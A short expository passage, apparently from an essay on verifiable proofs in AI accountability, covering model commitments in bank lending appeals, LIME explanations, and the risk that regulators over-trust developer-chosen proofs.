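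Proofs can still settle factual disputes that would otherwise block an appeal. Once the bank has committed to a model, it can't deny which one it used, and the applicant's lawyer can concentrate on whether LIME is an adequate explanation. Yadav and colleagues present their work as only one part of what a trustworthy explanation needs, since the explanation should also be faithful and hard to manipulate. Paris and colleagues want non-technical checks alongside technical verification.

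A regulator might accept a proof and stop asking about anything it doesn't cover. This is more likely if developers decide what to prove, because they can choose claims that are easy to prove and unlikely to embarrass them. The regulator could instead let auditors choose the procedure and pick the test inputs after the developer has committed to its weights.
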